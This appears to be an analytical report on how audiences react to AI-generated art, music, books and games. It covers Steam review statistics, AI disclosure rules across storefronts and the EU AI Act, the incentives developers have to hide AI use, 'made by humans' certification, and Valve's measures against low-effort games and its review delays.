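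Labels seem to matter less for songs. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) had 400 people in Britain and the United States each listen to three songs. Some believed all three were by human musicians, and the others believed all three were by AI. The two groups' ratings didn't differ. But the songs were in Norwegian, so most listeners probably couldn't follow the words, the part where they might have cared most about who was speaking. The researchers also planned the experiment to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed one the size of the penalty for stories, which is probably closer to 0.2.

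Listeners did score a song worse on every measure after reading that its maker had acted immorally, whether they thought the maker was a person or an AI. If audiences see hiding AI use as misconduct, hiding it could hurt a maker more than using it does, though nobody in this experiment had hidden anything.

*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, suggests that studies disagree partly because some ask people to compare works while others ask them to judge each one separately. Shoppers nearly always compare, so a small difference in ratings could become a large difference in sales. If 100 buyers are choosing between two similar games and all of them slightly prefer the one made without AI, the other sells no copies.

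*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, pools 191 results from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Labeling a picture as AI-made had small negative effects on how people saw it and how they felt about it, and a moderate negative effect on how much meaning they found in it. The size of the bias varied with viewers' age and the style of art. The experiments differed so much that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

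*Is there a "mind" behind the music?* reports that people may imagine less of a story while listening to music if they think AI composed it. If believing that AI made a work takes away some of its meaning, audiences should penalize AI use more in a personal essay or a love song than in a puzzle game.

### What people like when nobody tells them

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The typical person got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both made with AI.

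People who were most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% among those who liked it most. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-generated, even the hostile group chose AI about as often as someone picking at random would. They had no strong dislike of how the pictures looked. Between a third and two-fifths of people in every opinion group had an AI-generated favourite that they believed was made by a human.

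Liking a picture also made people more likely to think that a person had made it. They judged their own favourite to be human 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human 54.6% of the time. This helps explain why people can honestly say they have never seen good AI art, since they credit the good examples to humans and remember the bad ones as AI.

These pictures aren't typical of the art on open storefronts. AI artists submitted them, so they were presumably among the best of thousands of attempts. The test shows that good AI work can please people who object to AI, but it didn't measure how often AI work is that good. The blog's readers also aren't representative of art buyers.

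*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) found something similar with calming music. Of the 34 people who preferred the AI track, 32 thought a person had composed it. This is less striking given that about three-quarters of all listeners made the same mistake.

### What Steam reviewers recommend

Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. They compared games whose developers disclosed using AI with games that players tagged as using procedural generation, an older technique that builds levels or worlds from rules and chance. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3% of the time. The table shows that this gap varies widely.

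| Reviews of | AI-disclosing games | Procedural games | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Early-access games | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Finished games | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |
| Action games | 60.3% | 87.8% | 27.5 |
| Indie games | 78.0% | 86.1% | 8.1 |
| Simulation games | 73.8% | 75.4% | 1.6 |

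The procedural games are a favorable sample, because players only tag games they have noticed. They averaged about 66 reviews per game in this collection, while the AI games averaged 28. Many are also roguelikes, whose fans seek out randomly generated levels. The 17.9-point gap therefore doesn't show how AI games compare with ordinary ones.

The results for free games are puzzling. When Bazzaz and Cooper sort games by genre instead of price, the AI games in Steam's "free-to-play" category score slightly higher, at 74.5% against 73.1%. A few free action games with very many negative reviews could explain both results. For indie developers who charge for their games, the gap of about eight points is more useful.

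Complaints about AI explain very little of the gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-disclosing games mention AI, and 49.5% of those recommend the game. Excluding these reviews would raise the AI games' recommendation rate only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. The other reviewers who didn't recommend the games either disliked them for ordinary reasons or minded the AI without saying so. The first seems more likely for most of them, since angry Steam reviewers usually say what angered them.

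Bazzaz and Cooper also ran a regression that adjusts for price, early access and time played, but not for budget, team size or genre. AI games still did worse, with 37% lower odds of a recommendation. For example, if 87% of reviewers would recommend a game without AI, about 81% would recommend a similar one with it. Adjusting for time played is awkward, because people stop playing games they dislike.

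Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, chose a fairer comparison group, with games from the same ten Steam categories and between 30 and 5,000 reviews each. They searched negative reviews for words such as "AI", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy". The rate was 22.3% for games that disclose AI and 17.2% for games that don't. They conclude that AI games attract more criticism of this kind, but only 19 of the games that don't disclose AI had enough negative reviews, so the rate for AI games could be anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher than for the others.

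Players also call games made without AI lazy and soulless, so these words in a review of an AI game don't prove that AI was the reason for the complaint.

### Budget, team size and genre

Games that disclose AI use differ from other games in ways that would affect their reviews even without the AI. A solo developer with $400 is more likely to use AI art than a studio that employs artists, and also has less to spend on testing and advertising. Genres also differ in how much they depend on art and in what their fans will forgive. A fair comparison needs pairs of games that match on all these factors and differ only in AI use.

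Burton (2025), in *AI in Games*, comes closest to answering this question, with a study of nearly 10,000 Steam games that links AI disclosures to fewer reviews. Ross Burton of the data firm Game Oracle looked only at paid games and counted the reviews each received in its first month. Games that disclosed AI averaged four reviews and the others averaged seven, according to Digital Citizen. After Burton adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game, the games that disclosed AI had about 53% fewer reviews than similar games that did not, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

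Burton calculates that a hidden factor could fully explain the gap only if it made AI use nearly three times as likely and cut reviews by 22%. A tight budget could easily do both, so the calculation is less reassuring than intended. A developer who can't afford an artist has a strong reason to use AI, and probably can't afford much marketing either. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* lists budget, marketing and production quality among the factors that could distort the result. Having a publisher is only a rough sign of any of them.

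Game Oracle also reports that AI makes no difference for low-quality games but severely hurts those with high potential. This could mean that players expect more of a promising game. It could also be that a game that would have received only two reviews anyway has few to lose.

Even a perfectly matched comparison couldn't separate dislike of the label from dislike of the art. Buyers see a game's screenshots before they scroll down to the disclosure, and many may never read it. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of people couldn't say who wrote a story they had just read, although the author's name was directly above it. Some of the reviews are probably missing because players saw a picture they didn't like and moved on without thinking about AI.

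AI-disclosing games and other games differ much less in their ratings than in their review counts. Among games with at least 100 reviews, the typical AI-disclosing game had 84.6% positive reviews and the typical other game had 88.3%, according to Notebookcheck. This comparison covers only games that found an audience.

### What people say and what they buy

Game Industry Library's *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games* reports a summer 2026 survey of about 3,800 committed Steam fans, in which 31% viewed an AI disclosure negatively and only 17% trusted developers to be open about AI in art and sound. Tech4Gamers' *Games With Generative AI Labels Have Made Over $660 Million on Steam* mentions another survey, in which 63% of gamers had a negative view of generative AI in games. The 31% and 63% figures are compatible, since someone can dislike AI in games generally without holding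 a disclosure against a particular game.

Tech4Gamers takes the $660 million as a sign that most players don't care much about AI. The money came from 10,258 games, of which about 98% had made less than $100,000 each and twelve had made at least $10 million. The total mostly supports a weaker claim, that people will buy a game they want even if it contains some AI. We can learn little from it about the thousands of games that few people bought.

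Listeners' survey answers match their behaviour more closely. In late 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos found that 97% of people couldn't reliably tell AI music from human music, but became much less willing to engage with a track once they knew it was AI. *Dream machine* (2026) cites this alongside Deezer's finding that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, played by bots or click farms. The real audience for these tracks was therefore much smaller than the play counts suggested. People may have avoided them because they were AI, or never come across them.

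Book buyers can rarely act on a preference about AI text, because Amazon's store pages don't show whether a book contains it. Self-published novels that contain AI text have sold well, but their sales can't show whether readers would have minded if they had known.

Evidence on whether buyers avoid AI-generated creative assets is conflicting. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that customers on marketplaces flooded with AI-generated assets are choosing human-made ones. By contrast, buyers in the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied licensed many AI images even though they were labeled.

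### Works that audiences punished and works they accepted

The best-known case in games is *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game that sold millions of copies and won awards throughout 2025. In December, the Indie Game Awards withdrew the two prizes it had given the game. The awards did not allow generative AI, and the studio had said when it entered that it had used none, but it had used AI-generated placeholder images during development.

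Nobody argued that the placeholders had made the game bad. Players disagreed about whether the organisers were right, and their opinions ranged from full support for the game to demands for its disqualification, according to Clemson University's *Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers were enforcing a rule and reacting to a false answer. Most buyers had no such rule, and the game kept its reputation with them.

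Books had a similar scandal in March 2026, when the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers suspected that it contained AI-generated text. Its author, Mia Ballard, denied having written it with AI. Enough people had enjoyed the original self-published version to interest a major publisher. The readers who complained were judging the prose and guessing at its origin at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger came from disliking the writing and how much from feeling tricked. The case would be clearer if someone had sold the same novel with a label saying how it was written.

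The shooter *Arc Raiders* became a surprise hit despite its AI disclosure. Its developer has still complained that the backlash against AI has become "sensational", according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026). People buy a shooter mainly for the shooting, and players who dislike the AI parts can mostly ignore them. The disclosure also left less for anyone to uncover.

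The indie game *My Summer Car* has sold more than 2.5 million copies, and its disclosure mentions "some AI generated paintings found inside the main house", according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI now powers 20% of new Steam games*. These sales don't clearly show that players accept AI work, because the game went on sale in 2016, years before image generators were any good. Many buyers can't have been deciding whether to put up with AI.

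Small indie projects that use AI can be received well too. In *Do Our Opinions of Generative AI in Games Really Matter?*, a developer describes entering a game with openly labelled AI music in a game jam, a contest for quickly made games. All 33 comments on the music were positive, and only five people were unhappy that AI had made it. The judges were other developers, who might be expected to be harsher. But the game was free, and people are more forgiving of something made in a few days.

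Some players welcome AI when it does something a person couldn't. One reviewer in Bazzaz and Cooper's sample praised a storytelling game in which an AI plays an arrogant king who mocks the player's tales. No writer could script an answer to every story a player might invent, so the AI wasn't replacing anyone's work. Bazzaz and Cooper advise developers to use AI to meet players' needs rather than to cut development costs. Their sample can't show how many players welcome such uses, because they chose mostly negative reviews.

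Audiences can also change their minds about a technique. When *No Man's Sky* came out in 2016 with 18 quintillion procedurally generated planets, players called its worlds empty and soulless, much as reviewers now describe AI games. Its developers spent years improving it, and in 2025 it won a Game Awards prize for best ongoing game for the second time. Better planets could win over players who had objected to empty ones, but better work is less likely to win over critics such as the animation director Samuel Deats, who calls generative AI "a massive art heist" in a post quoted in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026). Procedural generation never faced that objection, because its rules weren't learned from other people's art.

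## What disclosure rules require and whether they inform buyers

Buyers who regard generative AI as theft need to know which games contain it before paying. On Steam, they rely on what the developer writes in a form. Valve created the form in response to a copyright problem, and informing players was only part of its purpose.

### From refusal to a form

In 2023 Valve rejected some games with AI-generated content. According to TechPowerUp, one small developer complained on Reddit that Steam's reviewers had blocked a game twice over "fairly obviously AI-generated" material that the developer didn't own the rights to. The decision took more than a week, while the developer's earlier games had been approved in a day or two. Valve said its reviews reflected copyright law and were "not an added layer of our opinion", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*.

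In January 2024 Valve announced that it would release "the vast majority" of games that use AI, as long as developers described that use in the content survey they complete before Valve reviews a game. Valve's *Content Survey* divided AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content was any art, code or sound made with AI tools during development, and developers had to promise that it infringed nobody's rights. Live-generated content was anything a model produced while someone was playing, such as a character's replies. For live-generated content, developers also had to describe their guardrails against illegal output, and Valve let players report such output from inside the game. Valve still refused adult sexual content generated live.

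The promise made developers, rather than Valve's reviewers, responsible for the copyright question. A game that Valve might have blocked in 2023 over art of uncertain origin could now go on sale if its developer vouched for the art. Valve also began showing much of each developer's disclosure on the game's store page.

Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. Developers now declare AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, writing and translation, along with any AI content on the store page or in marketing. They don't have to declare AI code helpers, according to VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, or AI used for office work, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Valve became stricter about content that AI generates during play, warning that it will remove games whose guardrails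 fail.

PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* calls the rewrite of Valve's disclosure form a clarification rather than an overhaul. That seems too mild, because the 2024 form also covered code.

The new line is also hard to apply to work that shapes a game without appearing in it. According to PCGamesN, the studio Larian ruled out AI tools even for concept art after a backlash over its use of them early in the making of *Divinity*. Valve's form wouldn't have required a label for concept art used only internally. By contrast, the *Tomb Raider* remake's store page carries a disclosure, although the studio described the final content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that such a game shouldn't need one.

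### Who checks the answers

Valve compares each developer's answers with the game and its store page before release. On November 3, 2026, it repeated that reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). In the same announcement, Valve acknowledged that reviews were taking up to 12 business days. Kerr (2026), in *Valve says Steam reviews are taking 12 business days*, attributes the delay to a large influx of games.

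The comparison works for violence and sex because a reviewer who plays the game can see them. AI art is harder to detect because the finished game contains the picture but not the sketches or layered files behind it. Unless the picture has an obvious fault, the reviewer has to rely mostly on what the developer says.

Players can also act as a check, but only if they read the disclosures. In a summer 2026 survey of committed Steam fans by the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo, 44% said they read AI disclosures in detail, 45% said they glance at them and 11% said they ignore them. The share of all players who read them in detail is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how carefully they read and these fans are keener than most. Reading also helps only when developers disclose their AI use. Brandon Sheffield, who directs the indie studio Necrosoft Games, told GamesRadar+ in *Steam’s required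 AI disclosure is the right move* that he is glad Steam requires disclosure "even if many devs simply don't disclose it".

### What other shops ask

Other open storefronts handle the question very differently.

| Shop | What makers must declare about AI in their work | What buyers see | Who is placed to catch a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Content that players see or hear, and content generated during play | The developer's description | Valve and players |
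| Kindle store | AI-generated text, images and translations | Nothing | Amazon |
| itch.io | AI use in asset packs; optional for games | Searchable tags | Other users |
| App Store | Nothing about art or code | Nothing | Nobody |
| Google Play | Nothing about art or code | Nothing | Nobody |
| Deezer | Nothing | A tag on albums with fully AI-generated tracks | Deezer, using its own detector |

Amazon has asked authors about their use of AI since September 2023. Readers never see the answers, so disclosing AI use doesn't drive away those who dislike it, and authors have little reason to lie. But buyers can't use the answers to choose books, and a reader who suspects that a book was made with AI can't find out whether its author gave a false answer.

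Many people on itch.io, a shop for indie games, sell asset packs, which are sets of pictures or sounds for use in other people's games. In November 2024 the shop began requiring these sellers to state whether they had used AI. It turns their answers into tags, with separate tags for graphics, sound, text and code. A developer shopping for art can search for packs tagged as free of AI. The tags matter more to developers than to ordinary buyers, because anyone who puts an AI-made pack into a Steam game has to declare it there.

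The phone app stores' AI rules mostly cover what an app does while someone is using it. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users flag offensive results. Since November 2025, Apple's review guidelines have required developers to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Neither rule requires developers to disclose whether AI drew the icons or wrote the code, so someone buying a vibe-coded app normally won't be told.

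Since June 2025, Deezer has used a detector to tag albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. The tags don't depend on makers' honesty, but they leave out partial use, such as a singer recording her own voice over a generated backing track. In September 2025, Spotify instead backed an industry standard that lets artists say in a song's credits which parts AI made. The credits can cover partial use, but only if the artist volunteers the information.

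### How far European law reaches

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act cover few indie works. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to meet one of them.

The Act requires companies that make generators to mark the pictures, sound, video and text their systems produce so that software can recognise the material as artificial. A song from a music generator might therefore carry a hidden mark when its maker uploads it to a shop, but the Act doesn't require the shop to look for the mark or tell the listener about it.

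The Act requires people who use a generator in their work to disclose deepfakes and some kinds of text. It defines deepfakes as AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Text must be disclosed if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither rule covers a romance novel or a painting of a dragon. A song that imitates a famous singer's voice could well be a deepfake, but for plainly creative works the Act requires only a notice that doesn't spoil the enjoyment.

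Games with live-generated characters come closest to being covered by a general duty to disclose AI, because the makers of AI systems that talk to people must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It may well be obvious to players, so most of what buyers learn about AI in indie work still depends on each shop's own rules.

### The quarrel over Steam's labels

The best-known opponent of Valve's rule is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and the Unreal Engine. In November 2025 he argued that an AI tag makes no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. In June 2026 he called the requirement "really irresponsible", likened the label to a scarlet letter and said it made success "much, much, much harder" for a developer, according to Koselke (2026), *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures*. By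 October he was accusing Valve of "forcing developers to write a political statement" that a "hate mob" then uses against them, according to Velasco (2026), *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant*.

Epic has a stake in this because it runs a rival shop, which showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025, and is adding more AI tools to its engine. Supporters of the labels disagree with Sweeney on principle. The composer Joris de Man says gamers have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell calls the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index. Brian "Burgee", who makes the game *Erenshor*, told GamesRadar+ that players also have "a right to choose what they’re supporting".

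Sweeney's two complaints are in tension. Buyers can't use the label to punish particular developers if nearly every game carries it. And if the label does reduce sales, that is because some buyers care about the information it gives, which is the best reason to keep it. He could fairly reply that both complaints are true at different times, since the first developers to disclose honestly would lose sales before the label became universal.

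His prediction about how common AI will be looks stronger for some kinds of use than for others. A research firm that held 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders found that 94% of studios use AI, though more than half said it wasn't deeply embedded in production (VGC, *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI*, 2026). The Game Developers Conference's latest survey found that 40% of individual developers used generative AI (Lane, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*, 2026). The difference is partly because a studio counts as a user if even one programmer has an AI coding assistant. A label for any use of AI would mark nearly every game from studios like those in the interviews. Valve's narrower question still distinguishes between games, since developers answer yes for about half of new ones.

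Players still want broader disclosure. In the Steam fan survey, 56% said developers should disclose the use of coding helpers such as Claude Code, and only 8% said they shouldn't. Yet coding was also the use of AI that these fans most often described as acceptable, mentioned about twice as often as prototypes and placeholder art. Many evidently want to know about AI use even when it wouldn't stop them from buying.

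### What developers told GamesIndustry.biz

In March 2026, PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative* reported on a GamesIndustry.biz survey of 826 people in the games industry, 88.4% of whom thought Valve should make developers declare generative AI use. Asked whether they agreed with requiring declarations only for content "consumed by players", 48.7% said no, 32.1% said yes and the rest weren't sure.

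Wccftech's *New Survey Shows 9/10 Game Workers Disagree With Epic CEO Tim Sweeney* reports the first result correctly. PC Gamer's headline says nine in ten want AI use "more fully disclosed" than it is now. The second result doesn't support that, because at least a fifth of respondents must have both favoured compulsory declarations and approved of Valve's narrow version.

The sample leans towards people who would not have to label their own work, which makes the rule easier for them to support. Nearly two-thirds worked at studios with fewer than 50 people, and 78.1% said they never used AI for anything. Still, at least 47% of the respondents who do use AI also favoured compulsory declarations. Even if every non-user backed the rule, the other 10.3 points of support would have to come from the 21.9% who use AI.

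Respondents disagreed more about the form a disclosure should take. A checklist of how the developer used AI was the most popular choice, with 51.9%, while 28.4% thought a simple yes or no was enough and 13.7% wanted a full description. Asked about their own game's page, 76.8% said they would declare AI even if they had used it only for concept work or efficiency, though for most of them this was hypothetical. One respondent wrote that developers disclose only "because currently players care" and will stop when players no longer care.

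### Why hiding pays

Valve's own advice in Steamworks is that customers appreciate transparency. Many do, but the developer has to weigh that against the ones who leave.

Suppose disclosing AI use would reduce a game's sales by 20%, while hiding it carries a 5% risk of exposure, which would reduce sales by 60%. Out of every 100 copies the game could have sold, a developer who discloses sells 80. One who hides it has a 95% chance of selling 100 and a 5% chance of selling 40, which averages 97. Disclosing AI use therefore loses 20% of sales, nearly seven times the average loss of 3% from hiding it.

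Harsher punishment alone can't fix this. If the chance of exposure is 5%, a developer who hides AI use loses only 5% of sales on average, even if exposure wipes out every sale. For disclosure to be the better choice at that risk, the punishment would have to cost as much as the sales of four such games. Valve could come close by removing everything a dishonest developer has on sale, but a first-time developer has only one game to lose. Raising the chance of exposure works better. If exposure cuts sales by 60%, disclosure becomes the better choice once that chance passes one in three.

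Nobody knows how much disclosing AI use reduces sales. If sales fell by about 6%, as ratings did in the experiments with labelled stories, hiding AI use would be more profitable whenever the risk of exposure was below about 10%. If sales fell by about 53%, the gap in reviews that Burton found on Steam, hiding it would be more profitable at any risk below about 88%.

The risk of exposure also depends on how many people play the game. A game with 200 buyers might face a 1% chance of exposure, and one with a million players might face a 50% chance. On the figures above, the obscure developer loses 0.6% on average by hiding and the successful one loses 30%, so the successful one should disclose. Developers seldom know in advance how popular a game will be, so they may be tempted to say nothing at launch and add a disclosure if it sells well. Steam allows this, although the developer has to contact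 Steam Support to change the survey after approval. A late disclosure doesn't prove that the developer planned it this way, since many were added around the time Valve rewrote its form.

The calculation leaves out conscience, which matters, since thousands of developers disclose AI use on Steam even though they would have little chance of being caught if they didn't. Their honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and undisclosed AI use also hurts developers who use none. Suppose that 65 of every 100 new games contain AI content and 50 disclose it. Of the 50 games without a label, 15 contain AI content, so a buyer who picks an unlabelled game to avoid AI still has a 30% chance of getting it. A fifth of Steam fans already think that few or no developers fully disclose AI art and sound.

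### A label on half the shelf

A disclosure label can be useful even when it is common. A label that covers half of all games divides them more evenly than one that covers 2%, and a buyer who objects to any use of AI can rule out far more games with it. 松本 (2026) reports in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* that some users are asking Valve for a filter to exclude AI games.

The label tells most other buyers less because it covers everything from fully generated games to handmade ones with an AI banner. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new games are careless, mostly generated work, and that all 10 disclose it. If 50 of the 100 games have the label, a labeled game has a 20% chance of being one of those 10. When only 12 had it, the chance would have been over 80%, assuming the same 10 were among them.

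A checklist would help buyers who object to only some uses of AI. About 60% of disclosures in one analysis concerned visual assets, so a player who objects only to AI visuals but avoids every labelled game misses roughly 20 acceptable games in every 100 new ones. Steam's free-text descriptions already contain some of this information, but buyers can't search them by category, and a third of the disclosures on games with few reviews are ten words or fewer.

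More detailed labels would need questions that two honest developers would answer the same way about the same game. "Did you use AI for art?" gets the same yes whether a model made one poster or every character. "Did a model produce any character's final appearance or voice?" is a better question. More questions would also give developers more chances to mislead, without making false answers easier to detect.

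### What would make "made by humans" believable

As AI use spreads, fewer labels are needed if they go on work made without AI. If 94% of games used AI in some way, buyers would learn as much from a badge on the other 6% as from a label on the 94%. Makers have a reason to avoid an AI label, but they would want to show the badge, so the problem would be keeping it off games that did use AI.

In January 2025 the Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors can use it after signing a statement that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling checks, and the Guild lists certified books in a public database. The game art studio Polygon Treehouse designed a free "No Gen AI" seal that developers can put on their store pages. Both rely on makers to tell the truth, but the Guild's mark has slightly more force because an author who lies breaks an agreement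 with the Guild, which owns the mark.

A certificate is credible only if cheating loses more money than it makes. Suppose a badge raises sales by 10%, and auditors examine one certified game in ten, always detect cheating, and end sales of any falsely certified game. A cheating developer then sells, on average, 99 copies (90% of 110) for every 100 sold by an uncertified game, so cheating is slightly unprofitable. If the auditors catch only half the cheats they examine, the average rises to 104.5 copies and cheating becomes profitable.

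Auditors have to be good, and they can't rely on detectors alone, because even a low error rate would label some honest makers as frauds. Working material is better evidence. An illustrator can provide layered files and rejected sketches, a composer the separate recordings, and a novelist months of dated drafts. Models can generate a few fake sketches, but a consistent history of a long project is harder to fake, at least for now. An auditor could also ask an illustrator to redraw a character on a video call.

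Somebody has to pay for the time an audit takes. The median revenue of small Steam games with any reviews is about $300, so an audit that cost $200 would take most of a typical game's income. For a studio with a hit, it would be a minor expense. Spot-checking one game in ten and splitting the cost among all applicants would still require a fee of $20 a game.

The certifier must also decide in advance what counts as human-made. In the GamesIndustry.biz survey, 82.9% of respondents approved of using AI for placeholder audio that actors would later replace, but the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur* over AI-generated placeholder images. A developer who took "made by humans" to describe only the finished game could honestly apply for a badge that some buyers would think the game didn't deserve.

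## How storefronts and communities limit low-effort work

A certificate helps a careful maker stand out, but it doesn't remove careless titles from sale. Storefronts can also refuse those titles, hide them or make them less profitable. All of these methods burden honest makers to some extent, and storefronts rarely publish figures that show whether the methods work.

### The October Next Fest and Valve's reply

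Complaints about low-effort games on Steam intensified around the October 2026 Next Fest. In *I want to talk about Steam Next Fest*, Gilliam (2026) warned that AI was "about to ruin Steam". Gilliam spends hours searching the shop for demos to recommend to readers of the games site Rogue, so every extra poor demo makes the job longer. Chet Faliszek, a former Valve employee, worried that PC gaming was becoming more like mobile gaming, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve veteran says Steam is "overwhelmed with slop and AI crap"*. In June, a blogger wrote in Indiecator's *Steam Next Fest Has An AI Problem* (2026) that they kept finding AI content that developers hadn't properly disclosed, and asked Valve for a filter.

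Others thought the festival still worked despite the low-effort demos. In GamesRadar+'s *Palworld lead calls Steam Next Fest a gamble that's "still worth taking"*, a lead on the game says most of the slop "sinks to the bottom and rots almost immediately". Player counts for new games are consistent with this, but someone like Gilliam still has to look at the demos before they drop out of sight.

Valve replied in late October at an event for indie developers in South Korea. Tom Giardino of its Steam business team said the company doesn't want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use", according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve acknowledges Steam's AI problem*. He said clones existed long before AI, and advised developers to keep adding features and personality to their games instead of relying on a single, easily copied mechanic.

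That advice helps a developer whose game is already on sale. Developers in Next Fest are in a weaker position. They must have a public demo live when it begins and can't release the game until it ends, according to The Raytrace's *Valve lists February 2027 Steam Next Fest as cancelled on Steamworks* (2026). A copyist therefore has at least a week with the demo before the original game can be released, and one of the people who copied Freya Holmér's game needed about a day.

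### Why a $100 fee deters so few

Steam's $100 fee is the simplest barrier. Valve asked developers in 2017 what the fee should be, and their answers ranged from $100 to $5,000.

Suppose a cloner uploads 50 games to Steam, paying a $100 fee for each, or $5,000 in total. One earns $10,000 in sales and the rest earn nothing. Valve keeps 30% of the sales and refunds the fee on the successful game, so the cloner receives $7,100 and finishes $2,100 ahead. A careful maker who has spent two years on one game also pays $100, but has no other games to offset the loss if it fails.

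If each clone independently has a 2% chance of taking $10,000, the cloner has a 64% chance of at least one success. A higher fee would stop this, but it would also hurt small makers. The last column below uses $300 in sales, roughly the median for reviewed games on Steam, and assumes Valve would still refund the fee at $1,000 in sales.

| Fee | Chance of a $10,000 success at which a clone breaks even | Result for an honest game that takes $300 |
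|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.4% | $110 gain |
| $500 | 6.7% | $290 loss |
| $1,000 | 12.5% | $790 loss |

A $500 fee would deter this cloner and most hobbyists. It would screen out games whose makers don't expect them to sell, including many that are carefully made.

Valve could instead charge more for each extra game by the same developer. If the fee were $100 for the first game in a year and rose by $100 with each later one, a single game would still cost $100, but 50 would cost $127,500. That works only if Valve can tell when 50 accounts belong to one person. It already asks new developers for identity documents, but these checks can delay them. In Probably Game's *Dealing with Steam Delays*, a first-time solo developer called Berk says he sent his documents in late September, and on November 3 Valve's tax contractor asked for his ID again. In the meantime he had no store page and had to postpone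 his marketing.

The best evidence that Steam's fee reduces submissions is a comparison with itch.io, which charges nothing. *Itch.io deletes terabytes of AI spam and enforces TTRPG disclosures* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that uploads to itch.io doubled in two months to 6,000 a day. That is about 180,000 a month, while Steam added 5,253 games in November. The comparison is loose because itch.io also accepts drawings, rulebooks and weekend experiments that people wouldn't put on Steam. The number of new games on Steam rose by 82% between September and November even though the fee did not change.

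### Slower reviews and missed launches

Valve tests every game before release. On November 3, it announced waits of up to 12 business days, compared with the usual three to five, according to VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026). Valve said much of the delay came from having to review games again after they failed. Kerr points out that Valve didn't address developers' concerns about generative AI.

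If failed games are resubmitted until they pass, the average game needs two reviews when half fail each time and 1.5 when a third fail. Valve could therefore cut its review work by a quarter, for the same number of games, by reducing the failure rate from half to a third.

Valve's *Updates to the Pre-Release Review Process* (2026) announced a longer checklist to help games pass the first time. Developers must now run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, because Valve had been receiving games that nobody had played that way. They must also check achievements and cloud saves, and mark at least five screenshots as showing gameplay. These are sensible tests of whether a game works, but they do little to limit low-effort output, since someone with 50 clones could do all the five-minute runs in just over four hours.

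Several indie games missed their launch dates while Valve worked through the queue. Most of the cases below come from Probably a Game and Radar Digital's *Steam* (2026).

| Game | What happened |
|---|---|
| *Food Devils* | Studio Daimon submitted it on October 12 and still had no approval on its launch date, November 3 |
| *Wheel Make It* | Came out nearly two weeks late, after Valve rejected a version with a menu option that a controller couldn't reach |
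| *10 Second Mixtape* | Waited 11 days for a rejection and 15 more for approval, and came out nearly a week late |
| *Australia Did It* | Slipped by a week, to November 17 |
| *Cubic Earth* | Stalled in review after its trailer had passed 60,000 views |

*10 Second Mixtape* would have launched on time if its first version had passed review, so the longer checklist might have prevented the delay. *Food Devils* had already waited 16 business days, four more than Valve's stated maximum. According to *Steam Build Reviews Take Up to 12 Business Days* (Veligano, 2026), the developer of *Pulse Drive* reported a 23-day wait.

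A delay can do more harm than the lost days alone, because indie developers plan their publicity around a release date. The developer of *Cubic Earth*, which had more than 6,000 Steam wishlists, reported complaints from players and lost momentum. GamesRadar+'s *Publisher shakes fist at Valve for delaying their game* describes a game that reached only 15 players at launch despite 11,000 wishlists. The publisher blames the delay, though wishlists don't always turn into players.

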